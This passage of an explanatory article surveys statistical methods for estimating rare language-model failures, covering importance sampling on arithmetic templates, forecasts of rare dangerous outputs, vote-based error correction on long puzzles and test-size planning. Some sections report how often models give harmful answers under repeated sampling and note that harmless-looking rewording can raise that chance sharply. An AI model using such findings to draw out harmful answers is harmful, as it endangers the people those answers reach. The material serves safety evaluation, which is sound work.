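The weighted failures add up to the correct failure rate of 0.1%. The estimate now uses about 50 failures, and its relative error is 14% instead of 100%. An ordinary sample would need about 53,000 questions to match that.

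With a weight of 1.98, even one failure among the questions without 2/7 would nearly triple the estimate. A tester who concentrates on the wrong questions will usually get an estimate that is too low, and occasionally one that is much too high.

### Learning which questions to ask

A tester doesn't know in advance that 2/7 is the troublesome fraction. Kim and colleagues find such values with the cross-entropy method, which the engineer Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the late 1990s. It alternates between sampling and adjusting the sampling:

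1. Give every value in every slot an equal chance.
2. Draw a batch of questions, run the votes and keep the failures.
3. For each slot, calculate what share of the failures had each value, weighting each failure by P/Q.
4. Move the slot's chances a tenth of the way towards those shares.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Mix in some ordinary sampling, so that no question becomes impossible to draw.
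7. Draw the final sample and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

For gpt-oss on the juggling-balls problem, 2/7 starts with a 3.2% chance of being drawn. If 82% of the failures in each round contain it, that chance rises to about 11% after the first round and 55% after the tenth. Updating in small steps keeps a batch with only two or three failures from changing the chances too much. Step 6 limits the weights: if a tenth of the final sample is drawn in the ordinary way, no failure can have a weight above 10.

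Because the method adjusts each slot separately, it can waste questions when failures depend on combinations of slot values. If a model failed only on 35 × 43 and 20 × 17, the method would also test it on 35 × 17 and 20 × 43.

Engineers have used the cross-entropy method outside AI for years. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists aircraft collision avoidance among the method's applications. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) estimates a chance of about 1.3 in 100,000 that the shortest route through a small network with random link lengths exceeds a limit. Reaching a relative error of 3% took about three seconds with the cross-entropy method and well over an hour and a half with ordinary sampling.

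The method can't learn from a batch with no failures, which is a likely result when failures are extremely rare. Kroese and colleagues solve this with easier intermediate targets. In the network example, the first round targeted only the longest tenth of the routes, and later rounds targeted even longer ones. This requires a graded score, but Kim and colleagues mark each vote only as right or wrong. If a batch contains no failures, their software leaves the chances unchanged and tries again. With a true failure rate of one in 100,000 and ten batches of 1,000 questions, it would have a 90% chance of finding no failures at all. The number of wrong answers within each vote could serve as a graded score, but the study doesn't use it.

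### How much work the method saves

Kim and colleagues measured the saving by dividing the number of questions ordinary sampling needs by the number their method needs to reach a 99% confidence interval of the same width. Their method's count includes questions from the learning rounds. For the results in the table, ordinary sampling made up a tenth of the mix. The smallest and largest votes used 4 and 16 answers for Qwen and Gemini, and 8 and 24 for gpt-oss.

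| Model and problem | Failure rate, largest vote | Saving, smallest vote | Saving, largest vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 0.095% | 1.1× | 156× |
| Qwen, fruit harvest | 0.31% | 5.4× | 17× |
| Qwen, remoras | 0.061% | 3.7× | 16× |
| Gemini, dice | 0.34% | 2.5× | 11× |
| gpt-oss, remoras | 0.017% | 3.3× | 3.6× |
| Qwen, dice | 7.2% | 1.6× | 1.9× |
| Gemini, popcorn | 2.6% | 1.1× | 1.0× |

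Voting over more answers usually increases the saving because it removes scattered mistakes, such as a slip that appears in two answers out of sixteen. The remaining failures come from mistakes that the model makes most of the time, so they cluster on fewer questions. The saving also grows as failures become rarer, because ordinary sampling then needs proportionally more questions, while a sample aimed at the right questions still finds failures.

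However, rare failures don't guarantee a large saving. gpt-oss had the lowest failure rate in the table, but its saving was less than a factor of four. Its few failures were highly concentrated, so the most likely explanation is that the learning rounds used much of the budget before they produced enough failures to learn from.

The reported savings are also somewhat optimistic, because Kim and colleagues tried many batch sizes and sample sizes and reported the best combinations. A tester with one attempt wouldn't know which combination to choose. Kim and colleagues say that the share of ordinary sampling needs little tuning, but raising it from 10% to 30% cut the largest saving from 156-fold to 85-fold.

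### Failure rates that a normal benchmark would miss

The next table shows the estimated failure rates with votes of 16. "None" means that the researchers saw no failures.

| Problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remoras (Template 0) | 0.061% | 0.025% | 0.033% |
| Mist crossing a city | 0.022% | None | None |
| Dice | 7.2% | 2.6% | 0.34% |
| Students' hobbies | 0.93% | None | None |
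| Popcorn | 4.5% | 0.37% | 2.6% |
| Sugar and water | 0.020% | None | None |
| Fruit harvest | 0.31% | None | 0.095% |
| Juggling balls | 0.11% | 0.052% | None |
| Eggs on tables | None | 0.16% | None |

All three models are more than 99.9% accurate on the remora problem. On a test of 1,000 remora questions, gpt-oss would have a 78% chance of a perfect score, Gemini 72% and Qwen 54%, so an ordinary benchmark could easily rank them as equal. But Qwen's failure rate is 2.4 times that of gpt-oss, and the 99% confidence intervals for the three models don't overlap.

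The models rank differently on other problems. gpt-oss is the only model that failed on the egg problem, where it often answered with the remainder after division even though there weren't enough tables for that answer to be right. Gemini was far better than the others on the dice problem and much worse than gpt-oss on the popcorn problem. Four of the rates in the table are above 1%, so the researchers' statement that all the models' error rates are well below 1% is wrong.

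The failure rates also count all errors equally. In one remora question, Qwen repeatedly gave answers such as 24.7% when the correct answer was 25%. In another, gpt-oss misread a whale's length as 192 feet instead of 1,920 and answered 100% when the correct answer was 10%. In these examples, gpt-oss made the much larger mistake, although it failed less often overall. The study doesn't measure the size of errors, so it can't show whether this difference is typical.

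### How far to trust the estimates

Reusing stored answers probably made some failure rate estimates too high. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 30% of the time. A vote among 16 newly generated answers would fail about 7% of the time. If the vote draws from a stored pool of 16 answers, the pool may contain too many wrong ones by chance, and the average failure rate rises to about 15%. With a pool of 40, it is about 11%. Qwen had the smallest pool and gpt-oss the largest, so pool size may explain part of Qwen's disadvantage.

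Drawing votes from stored answers also weakens the claims about problems with no failures. Kim and colleagues give these problems an upper bound of 0.00053%, the exact 99% limit for a million votes without a failure. But Qwen's pool contains only enough answers for about 100,000 separate votes of 16 answers each. If those were the only evidence, the bound would be ten times higher.

Despite the paper's title, none of the measured failure rates is close to five nines, which allows a failure rate of 0.001%. The lowest, for gpt-oss on the remora problem with votes of 24, is 0.017%, or 17 times that limit. To get true rates to check their shortcut against, the researchers first collected over a million answers per model for a typical problem. The check is convincing for these problems, but the method has yet to be shown to work where the true rate isn't already known.

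Even an accurate failure rate applies only to the mix of questions used to measure it. In the juggling problem, each fraction was equally likely. Gpt-oss would fail much more often than the published rate for a shop that often divides things into sevenths, and much less often for one that never does.

The method will be harder to apply to other subjects. Every answer here could be marked with a formula, while a medical question usually needs a human or another model to judge the answer, and has no obvious slots to vary. Kim and colleagues add that the method works poorly when failures are scattered. It may also work poorly when a model's answer comes from a single attempt, which is how most people use these models, rather than from a vote over several attempts.

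The study tested three small models but none of their larger versions, so it can't show whether a smaller variant has more rare failures than the full model. A full model would probably fail less often on school arithmetic, which would make its first failures harder to find with this method.

### Changing the model instead of the questions

Importance sampling can also work on a single question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't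 use it on most commercial models.

Angell and colleagues also sent 313 harmful requests to five open models 10,000 times each, without any special wording to get round the safety training.

| Model | Harmful at temperature zero | Harmful at least once in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
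| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The smaller Llama did worse on both measures, though the two Llamas come from different releases. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B looked equal at temperature zero but differed by ten points after repeated sampling.

As with worst-at-k, grading errors could exaggerate the danger in the last column, because another model judged the answers. If that judge flagged one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. The arithmetic study avoided this problem by calculating the correct answers.

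Researchers are still looking for simpler ways to sample rare outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses importance sampling to search for inputs that lead to a chosen output. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model and the question unchanged. Their software periodically checks unfinished answers and uses more of its computation to continue those that seem to be heading towards a failure.

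### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

Importance sampling makes rare failures easier to observe. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as record floods, offers a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, uses it to estimate how dangerous the worst of 90,000 queries would be from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries.

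The forecast starts from each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a single pass or fail, because two queries that both got safe answers may have chances of one in a thousand and one in a billion. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest scores, theory suggests a straight-line relationship:

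ln(share of queries above a score) = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries.

Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, or 10^−4, and the worst in a thousand has 10^−3. The size of the exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, and the straight line implies the same factor for every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of 10^−2.25, or about 1 in 180, and the worst in 100,000 would have about 10^−1.69, or 1 in 49. Both are much higher than the 1 in 1,000 for the worst query in a test of a thousand.

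Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both models from before safety training. Their forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and they report 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

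Some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, because the average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, despite a 72% success rate. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. A developer could use such a forecast to decide which risks need more testing, but it is too rough to certify a failure rate.

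In most of the experiments, p was the chance that the model would produce one specific sentence or keyword, because the researchers could calculate that directly from the model's token probabilities. It is only a stand-in for the chance of a harmful answer, which the model could word in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for the keyword anywhere in the text. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

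The worst query isn't the only risk. The chance of at least one failure over n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they started from 1,000 queries.

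None of these tests covered a change in the kind of query, though attackers adapt and users find new purposes for a model. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request in harmless-looking ways could change the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

The straight-line forecast also assumes that the worst queries in the test are similar to, but less severe than, the worst ones still to come. Failures like Gemini's on 35 × 43 may break this assumption. A random sample of 100 fruit questions has an 83% chance of omitting that multiplication. If Gemini rarely made mistakes on the sampled questions, the forecast would not show that Gemini gets 35 × 43 wrong about half the time.

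## A million-step puzzle solved with a mini model

If a model multiplies 35 by 43 wrongly, only that answer is wrong, but one wrong step in a long task can spoil everything after it. A model that gets 0.2% of steps wrong has an 82% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, a 14% chance of completing 1,000, and a chance of about 2 in a billion of completing 10,000.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini complete 1,048,575 steps of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves. According to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post from the Cognizant lab that led the project, Apple researchers had earlier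 found that much stronger reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a reason to expect that those failures were fixable. Its error model fits the collapse on long Hanoi solutions as an accumulation of small random errors, without a sudden loss of reasoning ability. If the errors are random, asking the language model again should usually correct them.

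### One move per call

The system, called MAKER, makes a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the current position, the previous move and a two-rule procedure. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that does not involve that disk. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and MAKER passes both to the next call.

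Short calls keep the model from reading its own earlier mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models make more errors once their context contains errors from previous turns, and that making the model larger does not fix this.

Short calls also make voting practical, because two long lists of moves rarely match exactly. With a 0.2% error rate, Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that assigning 1,000 moves to each call would cost about five times as much as assigning one, and assigning 5,000 would cost about 15,000 times as much as assigning one.

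MAKER repeats each call until one answer has k more votes than any other. The researchers used k = 3, with the first vote at temperature zero and the rest at 0.1.

It also discards any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks again. The researchers treat these as signs of confusion and call them red flags. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model considered moving disk 2 from underneath disk 1, so it counted three legal moves instead of one and kept disputing its own reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

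### What a lead of three does to the odds

Let p be the chance that one answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same alternative. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and this sequence is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. Since every winning sequence has such a mirror image,

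chance that a step goes wrong = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

chance that all s steps are right = (1 − chance that a step goes wrong)^s

Here are the results for 1,048,575 steps and an error rate of 0.2% per answer, assuming that votes are independent.

| Required lead (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0.2% | About 1 in 10^912 |
| 2 | 4 in a million | 1.5% |
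| 3 | 8 in a billion | 99.2% |
| 4 | 16 in a trillion | 99.998% |

Nearly every step ends after three identical votes, so the average is only slightly above three calls per step.

Each vote added to the required lead divides the chance of a wrong step by p/(1 − p), which is about 500 at this error rate, so the task can be about 500 times as long. The next table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of finishing.

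| Steps in the task | k at 0.2% error | k at 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 million | 3 | 8 |
| 1 billion | 4 | 11 |
| 1 trillion | 5 | 14 |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows only a little faster than the number of steps. Voting does not help a model that is wrong more often than right. If p is 40%, requiring a lead of three selects the wrong answer 77% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten does so 98% of the time.

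### Why the researchers chose a mini model

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured each model's error rate on a random sample of steps and projected the cost of a 95% chance of success. The $3,500 that *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* lists for GPT-4.1 mini is one of these projections, not the cost of the actual run.

| Model | Error rate per step | Required lead | Projected cost |
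|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, temperature 0.1 | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, temperature 1.0 | 0.40% | 4 | $4,900 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.9% | 6 | $22,900 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.7% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 23.4% | 15 | $11,500 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
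| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | None works | None |

The open model gpt-oss-20b had the lowest projected cost, but the researchers found OpenAI's service more reliable than that of the company hosting the open models, which matters over millions of calls.

Model size was a poor predictor of accuracy on this puzzle. GPT-4.1 mini had about one-eighteenth the error rate of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest variant, costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-4.1 mini but made about 160 times as many errors. It would have needed so many votes that the whole job would have cost twelve times as much as with mini.

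Without voting, a single pass through the puzzle with o3-mini would cost about $3,100, a third of its projected cost with three votes. That is close to the price of GPT-4.1 mini with voting, but o3-mini would have practically no chance of finishing. Any model used without voting would need an error rate below one in 20 million to have a 95% chance. A small model whose errors are frequent but independent can therefore be more reliable with voting than a considerably better model without it.

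This doesn't make small models more dependable in general, because voting can be used with larger models too. The cost table also omits the full GPT-4.1 and o3, so it can't show how much less accurate the mini versions were. Without voting, size helps with long tasks. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models carried out far more turns correctly, even when the small models were almost perfect on a single turn.

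### The step that took 18 votes

The 99% figure depends on the errors being independent. In a pilot, GPT-4.1 mini answered the same 10,000 random steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. At its measured error rate, each pass should have contained about 22 errors, so most of the errors can't have been systematic.

However, the pilot was too small to rule out a few systematic failures, which would be enough to ruin a million-step task. If one step in 100,000 failed this way, the pilot would probably have included none of these steps, but the full puzzle would contain about ten.

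In the full run, some errors clustered on the same steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. This happened on many more steps when the researchers counted long and badly formatted answers as votes. Discarding these red-flagged answers barely changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the double errors, so it may have been essential to the result.

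Step 10,241 still took 18 votes. The right move was to take disk 2 from the third peg to the second. In the wrong answers, the model read the third peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook the bottom disk, 14, for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. Since the right answer got three votes ahead only on the 18th vote, at least eight of the votes must have been wrong.

Luck played some part in MAKER's count. The wrong answers fell into two groups with the same move but different resulting positions, so MAKER treated them as separate candidates. If it had compared only the moves, the wrong move would have had eight to ten of the 18 votes.

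A single step like this can carry more risk than the rest of the task combined. If each vote has a 55% chance of going to the right answer and otherwise goes to a single alternative, requiring a lead of three votes selects the wrong answer 35% of the time. The other million steps together carried a risk of about 1%. When Meyerson and colleagues later drew more votes, the right answer pulled further ahead, so requiring a larger lead would probably have made the step safe. They have published only one full run, which isn't enough to establish a success rate near 99%.

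### A shorter puzzle that voting could not solve

The Towers of Hanoi suits MAKER unusually well because a known procedure determines every move, all the steps are alike, and two correct answers always match exactly. A few lines of code would also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues present it as a test of carrying out a plan rather than finding one, and they leave open whether important problems can be broken into steps this small. In a first attempt at tasks without a ready-made plan, they had GPT-4.1 mini divide multiplications into smaller problems and vote on both the divisions and the answers. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

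In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, where two rows of coloured pieces have to change places. They again provided a winning strategy, made one call per move and required a lead of three votes. The solutions are only a few hundred moves long. Success rates are in per cent.

| Model and pieces per side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
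| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2, 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 pieces per side but nearly always solved the longer one with 16. Evenly spread errors can't produce that pattern. If such errors had caused its failures with 14 pieces, it would have finished about 31% of the time with 15, even without voting.

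The cause was a handful of hard steps that the model got wrong more than half the time, while it made almost no errors on the rest. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to drop a piece from a long row of identical red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Numbering the pieces, like the disks in the Hanoi puzzle, might prevent both mistakes, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test this. GPT-5.2 is a full model and o4-mini is a smaller variant from an earlier generation, so this is not a fair comparison of full and smaller variants. Still, the full model had hard steps that voting could not fix.

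If the first votes on a step disagree, a method called LEAD has the model predict eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it. Each prediction includes the disputed move, so it counts as another vote. A model that fails from a hard position can sometimes get past it by starting one move earlier. For o4-mini with 13 pieces, LEAD used almost five times as many tokens as plain voting.

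LEAD still depends on disagreement to find the hard steps. With 17 pieces, GPT-5.2 often gave the same wrong answer in all of the first 17 votes, so the mistake would have gone undetected. Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the first round to 70 votes, and the cost rose to 21 times that of plain voting.

### When votes share the same mistake

A common way to measure the loss from shared errors is to convert N votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

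effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes to make errors less alike. *Model Capability Dominates* describes a related attempt, in which each voter got a different strategy for competition mathematics, and it did not help.

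Repeated votes from one model can be almost worthless for questions of judgement. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models asked to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. When the same model voted repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three votes removed almost none of the error.

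Different models shared fewer errors, but the correlation between open models from different families still averaged about 0.6. For voters who are each right with probability p, where p is above one half, Li and Hai's simplest model sets a floor that no number of votes can get below:

lowest possible error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine the votes in this model. For voters who are 80% accurate, with a correlation of 0.6, the floor is about 14%, so an unlimited panel would remove less than a third of a single voter's errors.

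A panel can even do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a vote among 15 models and 90.5% for the best one alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Pushkin and Abbé's results are more hopeful because the hard steps mostly differed between models. A second model seems more likely to help when errors come from slips than when they come from a shared misconception.

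Small models' most common answer to a hard question is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that a majority vote over 64 answers lowered small models' accuracy on most of the difficult science questions it tested. Neither the agreement among a few early answers nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens showed which questions voting would help with.

Extra reasoning doesn't solve this either. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models across 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. Unanimous votes may therefore reflect a systematic failure, and agreement from a reasoning model deserves somewhat less trust than the independent-vote formula gives it.

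### Passing a wrong result to the next step

MAKER never returns to an earlier move, so one wrong vote would send every later call a wrong position. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse the same risk for systems that check each intermediate result, keep the first one that passes and retry those that fail. Their guarantee is

chance that every step is right ≥ [(1 − r^R)(1 − a)]^N

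where r is the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, R is the number of attempts allowed per step, a is the highest share of accepted results that are wrong, and N is the number of steps.

More attempts reduce r^R, the chance of running out of tries, but they leave a unchanged. A check that lets through one wrong result in a hundred will still do so no matter how often the system retries. To guarantee a 95% chance of success, the system must keep a below about 0.05% for 100 steps and below one in 20 million for the Hanoi puzzle. Voting with a lead of three meets the Hanoi limit if errors are independent. It fails badly on a hard step, where most votes agree on the same mistake.

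The formula describes the worst case, in which no later step repairs an error. Liu and colleagues used pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and single arithmetic questions, so their experiments don't test how errors spread. But their arithmetic results show that retries can help a small model on one task and not on another. On three-digit addition in base 7, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 8% of problems on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, it solved none within 32 attempts.

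*Correction and Corruption* (2026) shows how much damage a bad intermediate result can do. Llama 3.2 received a worked solution from a Mistral model for each of 500 arithmetic problems. These solutions corrected 32 of Llama's wrong answers but spoiled 114 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Llama's solutions corrected 263 of Mistral's answers and spoiled only ten. Using a small model for the early steps of a task can therefore make a stronger model's later steps worse.

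*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in less structured work, 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the mistake before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence. Retrying did not help if the agents kept the false belief or faulty plan that had caused the failure.

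## A worked plan for comparing a full model with its smaller variant

None of the experiments above ran a full model and its smaller variant often enough to compare their rates of severe failure, but a buyer can do so with some planning. Suppose a company wants a language model to read suppliers' invoices and prepare the payments. The full model makes a severe mistake on 0.1% of runs and the smaller variant on 0.3%. The company doesn't know these rates, but it wants a test that would probably detect a difference of this size.

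### Decisions to make before the first run

The company first decides which invoices the result should apply to. It chooses all the invoices it received in the past year and samples from them at random. Picking difficult ones by hand would turn up more failures, but the failure rate would then depend on which invoices the picker chose, unless the company reweighted the results, as in importance sampling.

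Next it writes down a severity scale.

| Level | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1, minor | A wrong reference or description |
| 2, moderate | An amount wrong by less than $1,000 |
| 3, severe | An amount wrong by $1,000 or more, or payment to the wrong supplier |
| 4, critical | Payment to an account outside the approved list |

It then fixes the exact version of each model, the provider, the prompt and the reasoning effort. It uses each model's default effort because its own staff would use that setting. It also records the number of reasoning tokens, since "low" and "high" effort mean different amounts of reasoning for different models.

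Small choices like these can change scores by more than the difference being tested. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) changed only the version of a mathematics test, and scores moved by up to 3.9 points. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice science test moved scores by more than 5 points in most cases. Some small models matched larger ones when they had a lucky random seed, the number that starts off a model's random choices. Each run in the company's test therefore gets a new seed.

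The company also keeps the temperature at the setting it will use in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering it to make scores less variable, because that can turn run-to-run variance into systematic failures.

A separate set of 300 invoices is for trying out prompts and finding bugs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guideline from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, also calls for separate tuning data. Its suggested starting point is to keep only 20% to 30% of items for the final test. That would be a poor split here because rare failures need a very large final test, and according to a footnote in the guideline, absolute numbers matter more than percentages.

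### How many runs the comparison needs

The company accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist. With failure rates p₁ and p₂ and independent runs,

runs per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For severe failure rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.00399 / 0.000004, or about 7,800 runs per model. At that size, the company should expect about 8 severe failures from the full model and 23 from the mini. With counts this small, the formula slightly underestimates the runs needed, and a stricter exact test would need about 8,800 per model.

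Smaller differences take far more runs to detect. If the mini's true rate were 0.2%, each model would need about 23,500 runs, and at 0.15%, about 78,000. By contrast, if the full model gets 97% of invoices right and the mini 95%, detecting that gap in typical scores would take about 1,500 runs per model.

A test that is too small can hide the mini's higher rate of severe failures. With 1,000 runs each, there is a 22% chance that the mini will have no more severe failures than the full model, even though its true rate is three times as high.

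### More invoices or more repeats?

The 7,800 runs are independent if each one uses a different invoice. If the company runs every invoice five times, one misleading layout can cause all five runs to fail, so those runs provide less information than runs on five different invoices would.

With B for the variance between items and W for the average run-to-run variance within them, Miller's formula for m items with k runs each is

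variance of the score = B/m + W/(mk)

Repeats shrink only the second part. If r is the correlation between runs of the same item, which equals B/(B + W), the formula becomes

variance of the score = p(1 − p)/(mk) × [1 + (k − 1)r]

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the number of runs must grow to make up for the correlation. When failures are rare, r is nearly equal to the chance that an item that has failed once will fail again on the next run. With r = 0.5 and five runs per invoice, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so each model needs about 23,500 runs instead of 7,800.

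Repeating runs can still make sense because someone has to work out the correct payment for each invoice, and repeats reduce the number of invoices needed. With five runs per invoice, 23,500 runs need only 4,700 invoices. Suppose this work costs $10 per invoice and each run costs 20 cents. The table gives the cost of testing both models on the same invoices.

| Runs per invoice | Invoices | Runs per model | Total cost |
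|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,800 | 7,800 | $81,000 |
| 2 | 5,900 | 11,700 | $63,000 |
| 5 | 4,700 | 23,500 | $56,000 |
| 10 | 4,300 | 43,100 | $60,000 |

Using five repeats triples the number of runs but still saves $25,000. If the correct payments were already available for free, one run per invoice would be cheapest.

The company has to guess the correlation r beforehand, because running its 300 pilot invoices five times each would produce only one or two severe failures from the full model, far too few to estimate r. If r turned out to be 1, the company would need 7,800 invoices even with five repeats of each.

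Ignoring the correlation makes results look more precise than they are. With a design effect of 3, the usual standard error is 42% too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. Related questions cause the same problem as repeats. Miller found that allowing for shared passages in DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, tripled the standard error, which implies a design effect of about 9. If invoices from one supplier tend to fail together, the company should likewise treat the supplier as the unit.

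### What the repeats reveal

Repeated runs save money and also show which invoices a model gets wrong every time. If the smaller variant always misreads a particular layout, a written rule can handle it. Failures that appear in only some runs need a second run or a human check.

Five runs give only a rough classification. If a model fails on an invoice once in five runs, its true failure rate on that invoice is somewhere between 0.5% and 72%. The company therefore reruns every invoice with a severe failure another 50 times. It leaves these extra runs out of the failure rates because it chose those invoices for their failures.

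At the other extreme, a tester can spend nearly all the effort on repeating the same prompts. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeatedly sampled responses to about 90 safety prompts and found that models with similar scores on a few runs could have quite different failure rates. This method works well for studying those 90 prompts but gives much weaker evidence about the thousands of others that users might write. Broadwater also warns that correlated runs may make the calculated uncertainty too small.

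### Giving both models the same invoices

If both models read the same invoices, the company can compare them invoice by invoice. A difficult scan that defeats both then cancels out of the difference. The number of items needed becomes

items = 7.85 × [V + (W₁ + W₂)/k] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where W₁ and W₂ are the two models' run-to-run variances and V is the variance, from item to item, of the gap between their failure chances. The more often the models struggle with the same items, the smaller V is.

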